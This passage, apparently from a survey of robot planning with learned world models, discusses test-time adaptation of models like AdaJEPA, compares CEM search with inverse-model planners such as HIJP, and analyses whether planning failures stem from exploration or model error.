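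### Where the gains from adaptation come from

A robot can also correct its world model as it acts. After each replan, AdaJEPA (2026) takes one training step on the last five recorded transitions. Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *GOALPOST* that such updates mostly do not make the model better at predicting how different actions lead to different results.

They compared the predictions of the original and the adapted model for 64 candidate plans. The average change over all the plans is the "shared shift", and whatever remains differs from plan to plan. They then added the shift to the original model's predictions, or subtracted it from the adapted model's, and ran the planner again on an object-pushing task:

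| Predictions | Success |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.1% |
| Adapted model | 59.6% |
| Original model plus the shared shift | 58.0% |
| Adapted model minus the shared shift | 33.5% |

Nearly all the gain comes from shifting every prediction by the same amount. Since the cost depends only on the difference between prediction and goal, this has the same effect as moving the goal equally far in the opposite direction. Suppose the goal is to move a block to 10 cm, and the model always predicts a position 2 cm too low. The planner chooses actions that the model predicts will move the block to 10 cm, and the block ends at 12 cm. Adding 2 cm to every prediction is equivalent to setting the goal to 8 cm with the original model, and the block ends at 10 cm.

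A random shift of the same size did not help. In 32 settings where adaptation gained at least five points, adding the shift always helped, but subtracting it clearly removed most of the gain in only 18, so other changes sometimes matter too. In the object-pushing task, the original model solved 4.8 percentage points more problems with the shift and three rounds of CEM than with 30 rounds and no shift.

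### Search or a network that outputs the plan

With search at decision time, the same world model can work with any goal image, and a designer can add a penalty for passing too close to a glass without retraining anything. Search also doesn't need expert recordings. The Reacher recordings consist of nearly random movements. In tests by Du and colleagues, a network that imitated these movements reached 1% of the goals, while DINO-WM with search reached 79%.

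A network can also take a goal image as input. Du and colleagues' HIJP learns an encoder, a predictor and an "inverse model" that suggests an action from the current state and the goal. In training, the inverse model starts from any moment in a recording, takes a later image as the goal, and learns to predict the action that followed the starting moment. That predicted action must also lead to the right next state when the predictor applies it. To plan, the inverse model suggests an action and the predictor applies it, and the program repeats this for five steps without comparing alternatives.

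Across four tasks and four distances from the goal, HIJP succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for DINO-WM and 70.9% for LeWorldModel. Its success rate on Reacher was 81.5%, despite the random recordings. It also planned 1.9 to 16.5 times as fast as LeWorldModel. When Du and colleagues kept HIJP's networks but replaced the direct output with CEM, success on three of the tasks fell from 82.5% to 69.3%.

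One possible reason is that the inverse model suggests actions like those in the recordings, for which the predictor is more accurate. CEM may also have missed good plans, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. The advantage is also limited to reaching goal images. A new kind of cost, such as the penalty for passing near the glass, would probably require retraining the inverse model.

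The two approaches can be combined by starting CEM from the actions suggested by INTACT, another network that suggests actions directly. In Li and colleagues' tests, one round of 300 sequences was then enough on three of four tasks. On Reacher, the single round solved every problem, while the full search solved 85%.

### Exploration or model error

CEM explores only by adding random noise to its current plan. It uses none of the exploration methods from the theory of sample-efficient learning, such as optimism about untried actions, core sets or tests for unfamiliar states. Better exploration could help if CEM fails because it never tries a good plan, but not if the model ranks a bad plan above a good one.

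Jia and colleagues separated these cases by computing the predicted cost of a plan known to work. If it is lower than the cost of everything CEM tried, the search missed a plan that the planner would have chosen:

| Task | Model | CEM failures | Failures in which the search missed a better-scoring solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (robot manipulation) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
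| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 10 | 0 |

Searching four times as many action sequences raised the number of solved Push-T problems from 62 to 70 out of 96, but on Metaworld the number went from 45 to 43 out of 112. The problem on Metaworld was the predicted images rather than the cost function, which separated successes from failures well when Jia and colleagues computed it from the real final images.

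The result for Wall and the exploitation that Tian and colleagues found there can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. A search can move towards a plan whose predicted cost is too low while missing a good plan whose predicted cost is even lower.

A basic change to how CEM samples actions fixes many failures on the simpler tasks. CEM draws the five actions in a block independently, so they partly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5 = 0.45. In the Push-T recordings, the average's standard deviation is 0.89, because people and programs tend to keep pushing in one direction. Yin, Xie and colleagues instead drew one action per block and repeated it five times. Over three models and three tasks, this reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes with the same number of sampled sequences. At least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without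 a better model, although some of the gain may come from avoiding exploitation of the model rather than from finding plans that CEM had missed.

Model error seems to be the main obstacle on the harder manipulation tasks, and more exploration inside the model could make the problem worse by finding more plans whose value the model overestimates. Model errors also rose to half of DINO-WM's failures when the Push-T goal was twice as far away. RVFS responds to uncertainty by collecting more samples from its simulator, but sampling more from a fixed world model adds no information about the real environment. The planner can only avoid uncertain plans, or try them in the real environment and learn from the result.

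Mete and colleagues' OpTTA takes the second approach, using a 1982 idea from control theory. Like AdaJEPA, it updates the model on recent transitions, but it also adjusts the model to predict lower costs for the plans CEM is considering. As in Dyna, acting on a prediction that is too optimistic exposes the error. Over eight sets of tests with changed images, objects or dynamics, OpTTA raised success by 13.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA. On TwoRoom, however, both methods did worse than not updating the model. Making the model pessimistic instead gave worse results than AdaJEPA on both tasks where Mete and colleagues tried it.
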